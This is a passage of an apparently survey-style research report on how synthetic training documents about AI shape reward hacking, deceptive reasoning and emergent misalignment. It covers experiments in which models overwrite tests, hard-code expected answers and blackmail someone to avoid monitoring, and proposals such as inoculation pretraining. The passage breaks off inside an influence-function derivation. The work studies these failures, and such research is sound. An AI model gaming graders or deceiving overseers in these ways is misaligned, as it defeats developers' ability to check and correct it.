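The most harmful effects largely disappeared after more realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues tried supervised training on example conversations and, separately, reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Every version reduced test overwriting to zero or to a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero. All but one version also removed the increase in deception. After the exception, a version of the reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning was still at 1.5%, compared with 0.1% without the documents.

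Milder effects sometimes survived post-training. Models trained on the anti corpus still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised training. Models trained on the pro corpus hacked slightly more after every version of post-training, though some of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. Production models normally go through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, which would probably weaken these effects further.

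In a further experiment, the team gave the models supervised training for helpfulness, after which all of them rarely reasoned about reward. The team then ran reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted hacks as well as proper solutions. Hacking increased in all the models, but the difference that supervised training had hidden returned, and the model trained on the pro corpus reasoned about reward far more often than the others.

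The difference that returned was in reasoning, and the experiment gives much weaker evidence that the documents increased the hacking itself. The experiment was also small and used an artificial environment. Still, it shows that two models can look equally honest just after supervised training and then respond differently to the same rewards, so a developer can't test a data mixture only by measuring hacking at that point.

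### How many samples a rare hack requires

The overwriting rates of 0.02% and 0.09% are so low that a modest test would miss the difference. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of samples needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.0002 and p₂ = 0.0009, n is about 17,600. At that size, we would expect between three and four attempts from one model and about 16 from the other. The formula is only approximate with so few events, but it gives the right scale.

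By the same formula, distinguishing 4.7% from 9.1% takes about 520 samples from each model. Distinguishing 0.02% from 0.01%, the apparent benefit of the anti corpus on this test, takes about 235,000. Documents that prevent an already rare hack are therefore very hard to evaluate by sampling alone.

Even a huge sample can only show that two particular models differ, so a researcher also has to repeat the training. If σ² is the variance in the true hacking rate between repeated runs, the variance of an average over m runs with n samples each is

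σ²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn).

Increasing n shrinks only the second term. The number of runs also limits how low a significance test's p-value can be. With two runs in each group, there are only six ways to assign the four runs to the groups. A permutation test counts how many of those assignments would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, so its two-sided p-value can't be below 2/6, or about 0.33. With four runs in each group, the lowest possible value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

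### Documents that explain the hacks

Other experiments use documents mainly to teach a model about exploits. The best known is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025), which studied how a model's wider behaviour changes after it learns to hack in realistic coding environments. The researchers needed a model that knew some hacks. In one arm of the experiment, they described the hacks in the prompt. In the other, they continued pretraining the model on a mix of 1% synthetic documents describing the hacks and 99% ordinary pretraining text.

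During reinforcement learning, the models then began to use the hacks and became more broadly misaligned. The arm trained on documents shows that a model can learn an exploit from text in its earlier training and use it much later, without a reminder in the prompt.

Jose and Stastny (2026) explain in *Shallow Beliefs* that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried several corpora and dilutions before choosing this corpus at 1%. They chose this combination because it caused little misalignment before reinforcement learning and a lot afterwards, which suited their question about how misbehaviour spreads. The 1% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much text it takes to cause hacking.

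Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, this time with no ordinary text mixed in. Each model made two passes over the documents, or about 150 million tokens, followed by brief instruction tuning.

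The models learned about the hacks from the documents. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned the specific hacks in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But the training barely changed how the models behaved. On coding tasks without hints, the original models never hacked and the trained ones did so extremely rarely.

Even such a small increase can matter once reinforcement learning begins. The models were then trained on programming problems so hard that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The prompt did not mention the hacks. Each Olmo model learned to hack in both of its runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

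Both GPT-OSS models learned to hack in another set of runs, when the researchers accidentally left descriptions of the hacks in the prompt, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the GPT-OSS result. The models could carry out the hacks and respond to the reward, but apparently didn't try the hacks often enough to learn them without a reminder. Their post-training may be the reason. OpenAI had post-trained the GPT-OSS models before the researchers added the documents, while the Olmo models came straight from midtraining. The two families also differ in their pretraining data and design, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

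Golechha and colleagues also had to adjust the reinforcement learning to encourage exploration, partly by sampling more rollouts for each problem. Without these changes, the documents might have had no visible effect.

The comparison runs in this experiment turned off the loopholes but kept the rest of the training the same. They are useful for studying misalignment, but they don't show whether Olmo would have found the hacks without the documents. The Meta experiment offers indirect evidence on this point. The team gave other, untrained models ten solutions that had passed the leaky tests, and measured how often those models copied a hack into their own work. The solutions came from three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B:

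| Training of the model that wrote the solutions | Hacks by Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and reinforcement learning | 84.9% | 76.5% |
| Documents only | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen seems to have needed both the documents and the reinforcement learning to use the hacks in the documents, though it might have learned to cheat in ways the test doesn't count. If reinforcement learning alone had led Qwen to these hacks, Opus and Gemini would almost certainly have copied some of them.

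### Documents that condemn, deny or approve of hacking

The Meta team's documents condemned the hacks they described, but reinforcement learning still elicited them. A warning attached to information may do little to stop a model from using it. *Negation Neglect* fine-tuned a large Qwen model on documents that told a made-up story and repeatedly warned that it was false. After fine-tuning, the model treated such claims as true 88.6% of the time, up from 2.5%, even though it could recognise them as false when the same documents were in its prompt.

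A small experiment in June 2026, done in a couple of days, applied this idea to reward hacking. The researcher made a second version of the UK institute's documents, adding warnings at the start and end of each one that its contents were false. The researcher trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the unaltered documents and another on the version with warnings, and both copies became much more likely to mention the hacks. The researcher then ran reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests, twice for each copy and twice for the original model.

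The original model didn't learn to hack in either run. Both copies trained on the documents did to some degree. Their rates varied between runs, with no clear difference between the plain documents and the ones with warnings. But they mostly hard-coded the expected answers instead of using the hacks in the documents. Reading about some ways to cheat may have made them more willing to cheat in general, or hard-coding may have been the easiest way to pass.

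The comparison with the original model is also unfair. It spent most of its training learning to keep its reasoning short, as the prompt required, while the copies already did so and had more opportunity to discover that cheating paid. With two runs per group, chance is a serious possibility too. When the researcher repeated the document training with another random seed and measured misalignment before any reinforcement learning, the order of the two groups reversed:

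| Random seed | Misalignment, plain documents | Misalignment, documents marked false |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| Second | 14.2% | 7.3% |

These results are consistent with the Anthropic result in which the anti corpus reduced hacking. Those documents portrayed Claude as a model that never hacks, rather than describing a hack and then labeling it wrong or false. A developer who wants to discourage cheating may therefore do better with text about how the model behaves than with warnings attached to explanations of how to cheat.

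Jose and Stastny took the opposite approach by portraying hacking as acceptable. They hoped that the model would then learn to hack without concluding that it was a bad model in general, and so would avoid emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model during reinforcement learning that hacking is acceptable, can have this effect. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents in which hacking helps developers find flaws in their tests, and trained Llama-3.3-70B on an equal mix of these and ordinary web pages.

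The model adopted the new view by every direct test, approving of reward hacking when questioned and defending that opinion in debates. In reinforcement learning, it also learned to hack faster and more reliably than the original Llama, and was hacking in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps. The training prompt described the available hacks to the models, so new knowledge of hacks probably wasn't the main reason. The favourable portrayal of hacking seems a better explanation, although there was no control model trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

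The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment and seem to have made it worse. Reward-hacking models trained on the documents had combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. The ranges don't overlap, so a permutation test gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, almost entirely because of one test in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being monitored. Excluding that test, reinforcement learning raised the score by 0.134 for the model with documents and by 0.033 for the original model.

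In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents in which AI systems that hack their rewards also judge actions by their consequences. After reinforcement learning taught it to hack, a model trained on these documents gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had much effect alone. Documents can therefore influence which other traits a model acquires when it learns to hack, but a developer can't count on them to remove an association the model already has, such as one between cheating and being untrustworthy.

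Developers have also begun to use midtraining data against reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training examples made from real cases in which an earlier version hacked. In each example, the model notices the error in its reasoning, corrects it and completes the task properly. The examples demonstrate good behaviour instead of describing it. Xiaomi's team reports that they improved alignment but gives no figures. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts in the final reinforcement learning run, but the team had also removed leaked solutions from the environments and cancelled rewards for detected hacks, so the contribution of the midtraining examples is unknown.

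### From a concentrated dose to a trace

All these experiments add a high concentration of documents about reward hacking late in training. Such text would be a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens in a normal corpus. For example, the pro corpus of 149.9 million tokens would make up only 0.0025% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic warn that their method makes the facts in their documents artificially prominent, because they generated so many documents and placed them all at the end of pretraining.

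Synthetic documents also agree with one another far more than web pages do. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested what makes such documents effective by revising a poor set in different ways. The model absorbed the facts much better when the documents were more consistent and direct. Realism mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the sources was also secondary. Real text about reward hacking includes research papers, jokes, complaints and half-explained bug reports, so it probably has less effect per token than a synthetic corpus. But a forum post may have nearly as much influence as a paper if it is equally clear.

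The evidence on dilution is mixed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers trained models on 40,000 short documents about false facts and found that the models' internal activity was biased towards the subject of the documents. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text weakened this bias.

Jose and Stastny found that misalignment before reinforcement learning rose slightly when they diluted the synthetic documents. They repeated their document training with synthetic documents making up 10% and then 1% of the mix instead of half, which reduced the number of synthetic documents from about 56,000 to about 11,300 and then 1,500. The total number of documents stayed similar or grew slightly. Most of the increase in misalignment over the original model again came from the blackmail test. Jose and Stastny did not report how dilution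 affected hacking, so this result can't show that 1,500 documents are enough to make a model cheat.

The 1% is also a share of documents, not tokens. The synthetic documents averaged about 3,600 tokens, judging by the size of the full corpus. If the ordinary pages averaged 500, the synthetic documents would supply almost 7% of the tokens. Even this diluted mix was the last text the model was trained on before reinforcement learning. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, the same 1,500 documents would make up less than one token in a million.

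However, the work of Souly and colleagues on poisoned data suggests that a low percentage of documents can still have a large effect. In a post about that work, Anthropic criticises earlier experiments for fixing the poisoned share of the data. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share requires an unrealistic number of poisoned documents. But descriptions of hacks may not work the same way, because poisoned documents are all designed to teach the same response, while web pages about hacking compete with a vast amount of text about honest programming.

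Knowledge of exploits seems more likely than a disposition to survive in such small amounts. In the Anthropic experiment, realistic post-training removed most of the effect of documents about Claude's behaviour. In the UK and Meta experiments, knowledge of the hacks survived instruction tuning on 50,000 to 100,000 ordinary examples, and models could still use it during reinforcement learning. That tuning was much lighter than a developer's full post-training, so the comparison is only suggestive. The difference is still plausible, because reinforcement learning can start amplifying a hack after a few successful attempts, whereas a disposition has to influence many decisions and withstand training that pushes the other way.

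A direct test would pretrain three models on the same documents, placed at the beginning in one, spread throughout in another and placed at the end in the third, then give all three identical post-training. Researchers who pretrain models on stories of well-behaved or misbehaving AI have come closer, but their documents are about character rather than exploits.

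## Changing what pretraining says about AI

The most direct way to test whether text about AI shapes a model's behavior is to pretrain the same model several times and change only that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) to test for self-fulfilling misalignment. This is the idea that a model trained on many accounts of deceptive or power-seeking AI systems may expect an AI assistant to behave that way, and then do so itself when it plays the assistant.

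### Four versions of one pretraining run

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The main comparison has four versions of the data:

- **Unfiltered:** the web text as it was.
- **Filtered:** the same text after a blocklist had removed discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The blocklist caught 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the team filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining text.
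- **Misaligned examples added:** the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the misaligned action.
- **Aligned examples added:** the same, except that the AI takes the aligned action.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents depict situations like those in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. No documents match the textbook questions, so those show whether an effect generalises.

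The table shows the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. It also includes two models that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining.

| Training data | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training | Textbook, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
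| Misaligned examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Aligned examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |

A model that picks at random would score 50%, and both the unfiltered base model and the one with misaligned examples throughout score close to that. The aligned examples had a much clearer effect. They cut the rate almost as far on the textbook questions as on the article questions, so the model had learned something more general than the right answers to particular scenarios.

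Filtering is the only intervention that changes human-written text, so it is the most relevant to an ordinary data mixture. It lowered the base model's rate by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. But a blocklist that catches 9.3% of a web corpus probably also removes a lot of harmless writing about technology. A model trained on little text about AI might also just pick the option that sounds nicer.

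The synthetic documents moved the base models further when they were added only in midtraining than when they were included throughout, even though the midtraining-only models saw about 500 million tokens of them, compared with 5.5 billion. When Tice and colleagues instead put 500 million tokens into a final stage of one billion, the base models' rate on the article questions was 73.5% with misaligned examples and 0.9% with aligned ones. A developer can therefore add such documents late, without repeating all of pretraining.

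The main weakness of this evidence about reward hacking is that the models only choose between two described actions, answering with one letter, and never write code or try to get past a grader. Tice and colleagues say they measure propensity and not execution, because models of this size can't do the agentic tasks that a more realistic test would need. The standard errors, mostly one or two points, cover only changes in the wording and order of the options. The team trained one model per condition, using about 20,000 GPU-hours for each, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary between repeated training runs.

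### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. It did not include reinforcement learning.

The benefit of filtering mostly disappeared, falling from 14 points to 4 on the article questions. The benefit of aligned examples throughout pretraining fell from 36 points to 22. A 22-point benefit is still substantial after so much further training, but the post-training didn't target the deception and loss of control that the questions cover. Its safety data mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. The Allen Institute's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 15% on the article questions with no special documents. It differs from Tice's models in many ways, but its score suggests that a developer can reach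 a similar rate by other means.

The model with misaligned examples throughout ended up at 27%, below the unfiltered model's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, in which Li and colleagues (2025) found that toxic text in pretraining helps a model form an internal representation of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to correct later. If a model can distinguish toxic language from other language, later training can suppress it specifically.

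That explanation only partly fits the questionnaire results. Post-training included little about power-seeking AI, so it is unclear what would have targeted the behaviour. The model's rate had also dropped sharply within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before any post-training, even though misaligned documents still made up the same share of the data. And the models trained on misaligned examples only in midtraining stayed about 10 points above the unfiltered model. If bad examples do help, the benefit seems to depend on including them early, but with one run per condition, the whole pattern could be random variation between training runs.

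Applying the toxicity result directly to cheating would also be risky. Li and colleagues wanted to correct a model, and a developer who penalises hacks might well benefit if the model has a clear concept of hacking. But reinforcement learning with a faulty grader rewards hacks, and that concept could then help the model find more of them.

### The same documents before reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) adds the reinforcement learning that the original experiment lacked. It compares three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice's aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another was trained on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning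 questions, without safety training that might blur the comparison.

On Tice's questionnaire, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The order did not hold in ordinary conversations. There, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents.

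The agentic tests included coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly, such as writing a program that must run impossibly fast or be impossibly short. A model that passes must have cheated, so these tasks measure reward hacking directly. The three models' average results across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly. That average could hide an effect on the coding tasks alone, but they aren't among the tests the post highlights as showing differences between the models.

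OpenAI's explanation for the odd results is that both sets of documents make alignment failures more salient, which may help the model learn good behaviour from later training whichever way the documents lean. If so, whether the data discusses AI misbehaviour at all matters more than which way it leans. This is still a guess, because no version of the model was trained on the same amount of unrelated text. The experiment also tested only one kind of document, in one amount, added at one point in training, and its reinforcement learning was not designed to reward cheating. A hackable environment might have revealed a difference between the two sets of documents.

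### A motivation that 164 examples overturned

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) use the name "alignment midtraining" for continuing to pretrain a base model on documents about how it should behave. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, they studied what happens when later training contradicts those documents. To avoid interference from what models already know, they invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages.

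The clerk can follow either of two motivations. One is a charter of rules, which share out the work among qualified crews and never mention cost. The other is profit, which means hiring the cheapest crew. The experiment had four steps:

1. A base model trains on documents about clerks who follow the charter, or on documents about clerks who maximise profit.
2. It learns to follow instructions from ordinary conversations.
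3. It trains on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and profit lead to the same choice, so the examples fit both motivations equally well.
4. The team tests it on assignments where the two motivations lead to different choices.

After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew in 90% of the tests. The version trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew in 92%. Both versions saw the same examples in step 3, so the difference in how they interpreted those examples came from the documents.

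The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones showing the clerk acting on the opposite motivation. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. In the reverse experiment, profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46%. The team ran most conditions only once, but the pattern recurred in smaller models and with other amounts of midtraining, and a 77-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

When asked about the charter, the version that had seen the conflicting examples knew the rules, recited them and said it preferred them to profit about as often as the version that had not. The damage appeared in its choices, which had become much more sensitive to price. It hired the charter's crew less often as that crew's cost rose.

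Baines and colleagues also replaced the examples in step 3 with reinforcement learning, using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. With supervised examples, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points over a control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, and both the midtrained model and the control mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, midtraining gave a moderate advantage that reinforcement learning reduced slightly. In some of these attempts, the model quoted the charter word for word but still hired the cheapest crew.

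The models drifted towards profit even though the rewarded tasks never favoured it over the charter. One plausible reason is that comparing prices is far easier than applying an ordered list of rules. A model that tries both methods will get the right answer more reliably by comparing prices, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever method succeeds more often. Hacks have the same advantage over honest solutions on hard programming tasks.

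The team also tested rules that the documents described but the later examples never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter, compared with 19% for the control. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without worked cases of a clerk applying them. In a separate test with an invented programming language, "Python 4", models became less likely to follow the rules missing from the examples as fine-tuning went on. If the same is true of rules against cheating, a developer can't rely on a written general principle to cover loopholes that no example shows.

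### Whether the results conflict

Tice and colleagues found an effect that persisted through millions of conversations, although 164 examples could overturn the effect that Baines and colleagues found. These findings are compatible because the conversations in the Tice study had little to do with the questionnaire. They resemble the ambiguous examples in the Baines study, which left the midtrained motivation almost intact.

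*Model spec midtraining* (2026) describes training a model on documents that discuss its developer's rules and the reasons for them, before fine-tuning it on examples of good behaviour. Models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if their documents explain the examples differently. Anthropic reports that adding 41 million tokens of such documents gave better results than fine-tuning alone at every scale tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 fine-tuning examples. In these tests the fine-tuning agreed with the documents, so the two reinforced each other.

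Unrelated training can erase the effect of these documents, though. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used about 3,000 synthetic documents to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers, but this advantage had disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. Their documents came to about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues used in midtraining alone, and they trained only a small set of added parameters. Either difference might explain why the effect faded much sooner.

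Reinforcement learning in a hackable environment also supplies conflicting examples, because every successful hack rewards the model for cheating, which contradicts any document about honest AI. Two per cent of conflicting examples is also realistic, since 1.2% of o4-mini's solutions in *Countdown-Code* were hacks. Baines's result therefore suggests that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI would do little to stop a model from learning to hack once hacks are rewarded. In an appendix, Tice and colleagues similarly found that aligned documents failed to protect models from emergent misalignment.

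The studies disagree more seriously about measurement. Baines's contaminated models would have passed a questionnaire about the charter even though they broke it in most of their assignments. The shift that Tice and colleagues measured may be real and still be a poor predictor of what the models would do with access to a test file. The four models are public, so another team could settle this by giving them identical reinforcement learning with a grader they can fool. The tasks would have to be easy, because the unfiltered model solves only 35% of a set of school word problems.

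Pretraining could still affect how soon a model first hacks. A model that expects AI assistants to be honest might try cheating less often, and reinforcement learning can't reward a hack that the model never tries. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic found small changes of this kind after training on documents about Claude. Less frequent attempts would delay hacking, but the long training runs that developers now use leave plenty of time for a model to try a rare hack.

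### How far later misbehaviour spreads

Pretraining might also affect how far misbehavior spreads once a model has learned it. Askin and colleagues trained their small models on misaligned answers to one hard task, and misaligned answers spread further to other cases in the models whose pretraining data had contained more of them.

To check whether the final training had simply worked better on models with more misaligned pretraining, Askin and colleagues divided the misbehaviour rate elsewhere by the rate on the combination of task and domain they had trained. This ratio also rose with more misaligned pretraining, from 20% to 37%, so the misbehaviour spread further relative to its rate on the trained combination. For an easy task, the ratio stayed between 27% and 31%.

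The measure counts every misaligned answer, including any left over from pretraining that the alignment stage failed to remove. But both tasks used the same four aligned models, so leftover misaligned answers should have produced a rise in the easy case too. The more serious problem is that the pretraining mixtures were more extreme than any real corpus. Even in the mixture with the fewest misaligned examples, almost a third showed the misaligned answer, whereas stories about misbehaving AI are a tiny part of the web.

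If the pattern holds in larger models, the text used early in training could matter most for behaviour that the model has learned poorly. Cheating on difficult coding tasks might be an example, but nobody has tested this.

### Pretraining on well-meaning hackers

A more unusual proposal is to limit the damage from reward hacking, on the assumption that some of it will happen. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Elliott suggested adding synthetic documents to the pretraining data about AIs that exploit faulty rewards during training but are otherwise good. The AIs in these documents readily admit what they did and never cheat once people are relying on them. Elliott calls this inoculation pretraining, by analogy with inoculation prompting.

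The argument rests on a theory that Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out. According to this theory, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Elliott treats each episode of training as evidence about which character the assistant is. By Bayes' rule, after a hack,

P(character | hack) ∝ P(hack | character) × P(character).

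Suppose that pretraining and instruction tuning leave a model 90% confident that it is a good AI that doesn't hack and 9.9% that it is a malicious one, with 0.1% for a good AI that hacks. Suppose also that the good AI hacks 1% of the time when it has the chance, and each of the others 50%. These figures are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Character | Before any hack | After one hack | Before, with added documents | After one hack, with added documents |
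|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, doesn't hack | 90% | 15% | 80.1% | 7% |
| Malicious | 9.9% | 84% | 9.9% | 46% |
| Good, but hacks | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 47% |

The added documents make a well-meaning hacker as likely an explanation for a single hack as a malicious character. Otherwise, the malicious character is the best explanation, which would account for emergent misalignment.

The arithmetic also shows why Elliott doesn't expect ordinary alignment pretraining to be enough. In this example, each hack multiplies the odds of the malicious character over the good one by 50. If documents about good AI made the malicious character 50 times less likely at the start, one more hack would cancel that out, and a reinforcement learning run can contain thousands. The malicious character and the well-meaning hacker are equally likely to hack, so hacking doesn't change the odds between them. Only the earlier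 data or some other kind of evidence can shift those odds.

Elliott concedes that such documents might encourage hacking by making it more salient, so that it starts earlier, happens more often and becomes a habit that carries over into real use. But Elliott argues that developers would still train against hacking, with the documents as a fallback, and that models will probably discover hacks by themselves anyway. Some models do discover them on some tasks, but the GPT-OSS models that Golechha and colleagues trained never learned to hack without hints in the prompt, even after training on documents about the hacks.

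Another reader asked whether AIs that see hacking as compatible with goodness might more easily become schemers or be harder to catch. The wider family of "spillway" designs tries to channel reward hacking into a comparatively harmless motive. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* acknowledges a related risk, that training might strengthen this motive until it replaces the good ones.

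*Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a more speculative concern about all synthetic documents of this kind. A capable model might recognise them as fabrications and conclude that its creators had tried to manipulate it. One reply is that the developer can tell the model what the documents are for. There is no evidence yet that models react with distrust.

The experiment by Jose and Stastny is the closest test that involves actual reward hacking, and its results count against the idea. Their documents presented hacking as acceptable, and the model learned to hack faster without becoming any less misaligned. Elliott's documents would instead describe the whole character of an AI that hacks in training and behaves well elsewhere, which might give the model a clearer alternative to a malicious character. But Tice and colleagues tested stories about character, by rewriting classic novels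 to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, and these reduced misaligned choices far less than documents that addressed the tested situations directly.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with a related method. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, and wrote documents in which this token marks a "quarantine" mode. AIs in the documents may misbehave in that mode, for safety research, and behave normally outside it. The team trained the model on 300 million tokens of these documents, then did some ordinary instruction tuning. Next, they trained it to give dangerous advice, with a prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token.

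The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The documents therefore limited how far the bad behaviour spread, though plain inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about equally well on the broader tests.

The method also worked under reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice, which is closer to the situation Elliott has in mind. Misalignment approached its maximum without protection, but with documents covering several kinds of misbehaviour it stayed near the minimum outside quarantine mode in every run. Inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. However, inoculation prompting did better when training combined the dangerous advice with a precise instruction-following task.

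The protection was fragile in other ways. Telling the model that it was "in quarantine mode" in ordinary words instead of using the special token raised risky advice from 21% to 51%. Using six times as many documents weakened the protection, perhaps because the model learned the examples of bad behaviour better than the condition attached to them. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one. In the supervised experiments, documents about an AI that constantly talks about baking when in quarantine mode also gave some protection, so part of the benefit there came from having a separate mode at all.

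O'Brien and colleagues rewarded models for bad advice and did not test hacks of a coding environment. Their models also learned the rewarded behaviour in quarantine mode, as intended. Text of this kind may therefore help contain the consequences of reward hacking, but developers would still have to fix the grader to stop the hacking itself.

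## How training-data attribution works and how it is checked

The experiments that added or removed documents each tested a change the researchers had chosen in advance, and every new change requires more training. Data attribution takes one trained model and one behaviour, and estimates how leaving out each training document would have changed that behaviour. If these estimates are accurate, researchers could search a whole corpus for text that makes a model more likely to cheat, without first guessing what kind of text that is.

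### The effect of removing data

Let f(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour of a model with parameters θ, such as the log-probability it gives to a certain answer. If θ_{−S} are the parameters that the same training would have produced without a set of documents S, the effect of removing S is

Δ(S) = f(θ_{−S}) − f(θ).

Training also depends on random choices, such as the order of the documents. Averaging Δ(S) over many runs describes the training procedure in general, while holding the random choices fixed describes one particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls the second approach single-model attribution.

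In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing the whole mixture. They warn that an estimate for one of these changes may not hold for another. Most attribution methods calculate the effect of a slight change in weight, because calculus gives it directly, and then use that result to predict the effects of the other two changes.

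### The influence function

Suppose that training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss over N examples, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ). Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss on one example, z. The best parameters shift to a new point θ_ε. The gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, is zero at the new minimum:

∇J(θ_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

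H · (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for dθ/dε and applying the chain rule gives the influence of z on the behaviour:

I_f(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The last factor is the direction that increases the loss on z, and the minus sign reverses it because training reduces loss. The inverse Hessian converts this direction into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss curves less. The first factor measures how much that shift changes the behaviour. Removing z means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted effect of removal is −I_f(z)/N.

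The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, that training reaches this minimum, and that the change in z's weight is small. Language models violate the assumptions about the minimum, since many settings of the parameters fit the data equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the formula then estimates how the final parameters would move to fit z slightly better, with a penalty for moving far or for changing the model's outputs on other data. This is narrower than estimating what would have happened if z had been left out from the start. Grosse and colleagues expect the formula to miss major reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex new circuit.

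### From single examples to the mixture

Influences add up. If every example in domain D gains the same small weight, the combined push is the sum of the separate pushes, so the effect on f is the sum of I_f(z) over the domain. In a data mixture, the n examples of a domain divide its share w between them, and each has a weight of w/n. The effect of raising w is therefore the sum of the influences divided by n, which is the domain's average influence, Ī. Since shares add up to 1, moving a small share δ from domain B to domain A changes the behaviour by about

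δ × (Ī_A − Ī_B).

A model with one parameter shows that this works. Let the loss on domain A be ½(θ − a)² and the loss on domain B be ½(θ − b)², so that A pulls the parameter towards a and B pulls it towards b. With shares w and 1 − w, the total loss is lowest at

θ* = wa + (1 − w)b.

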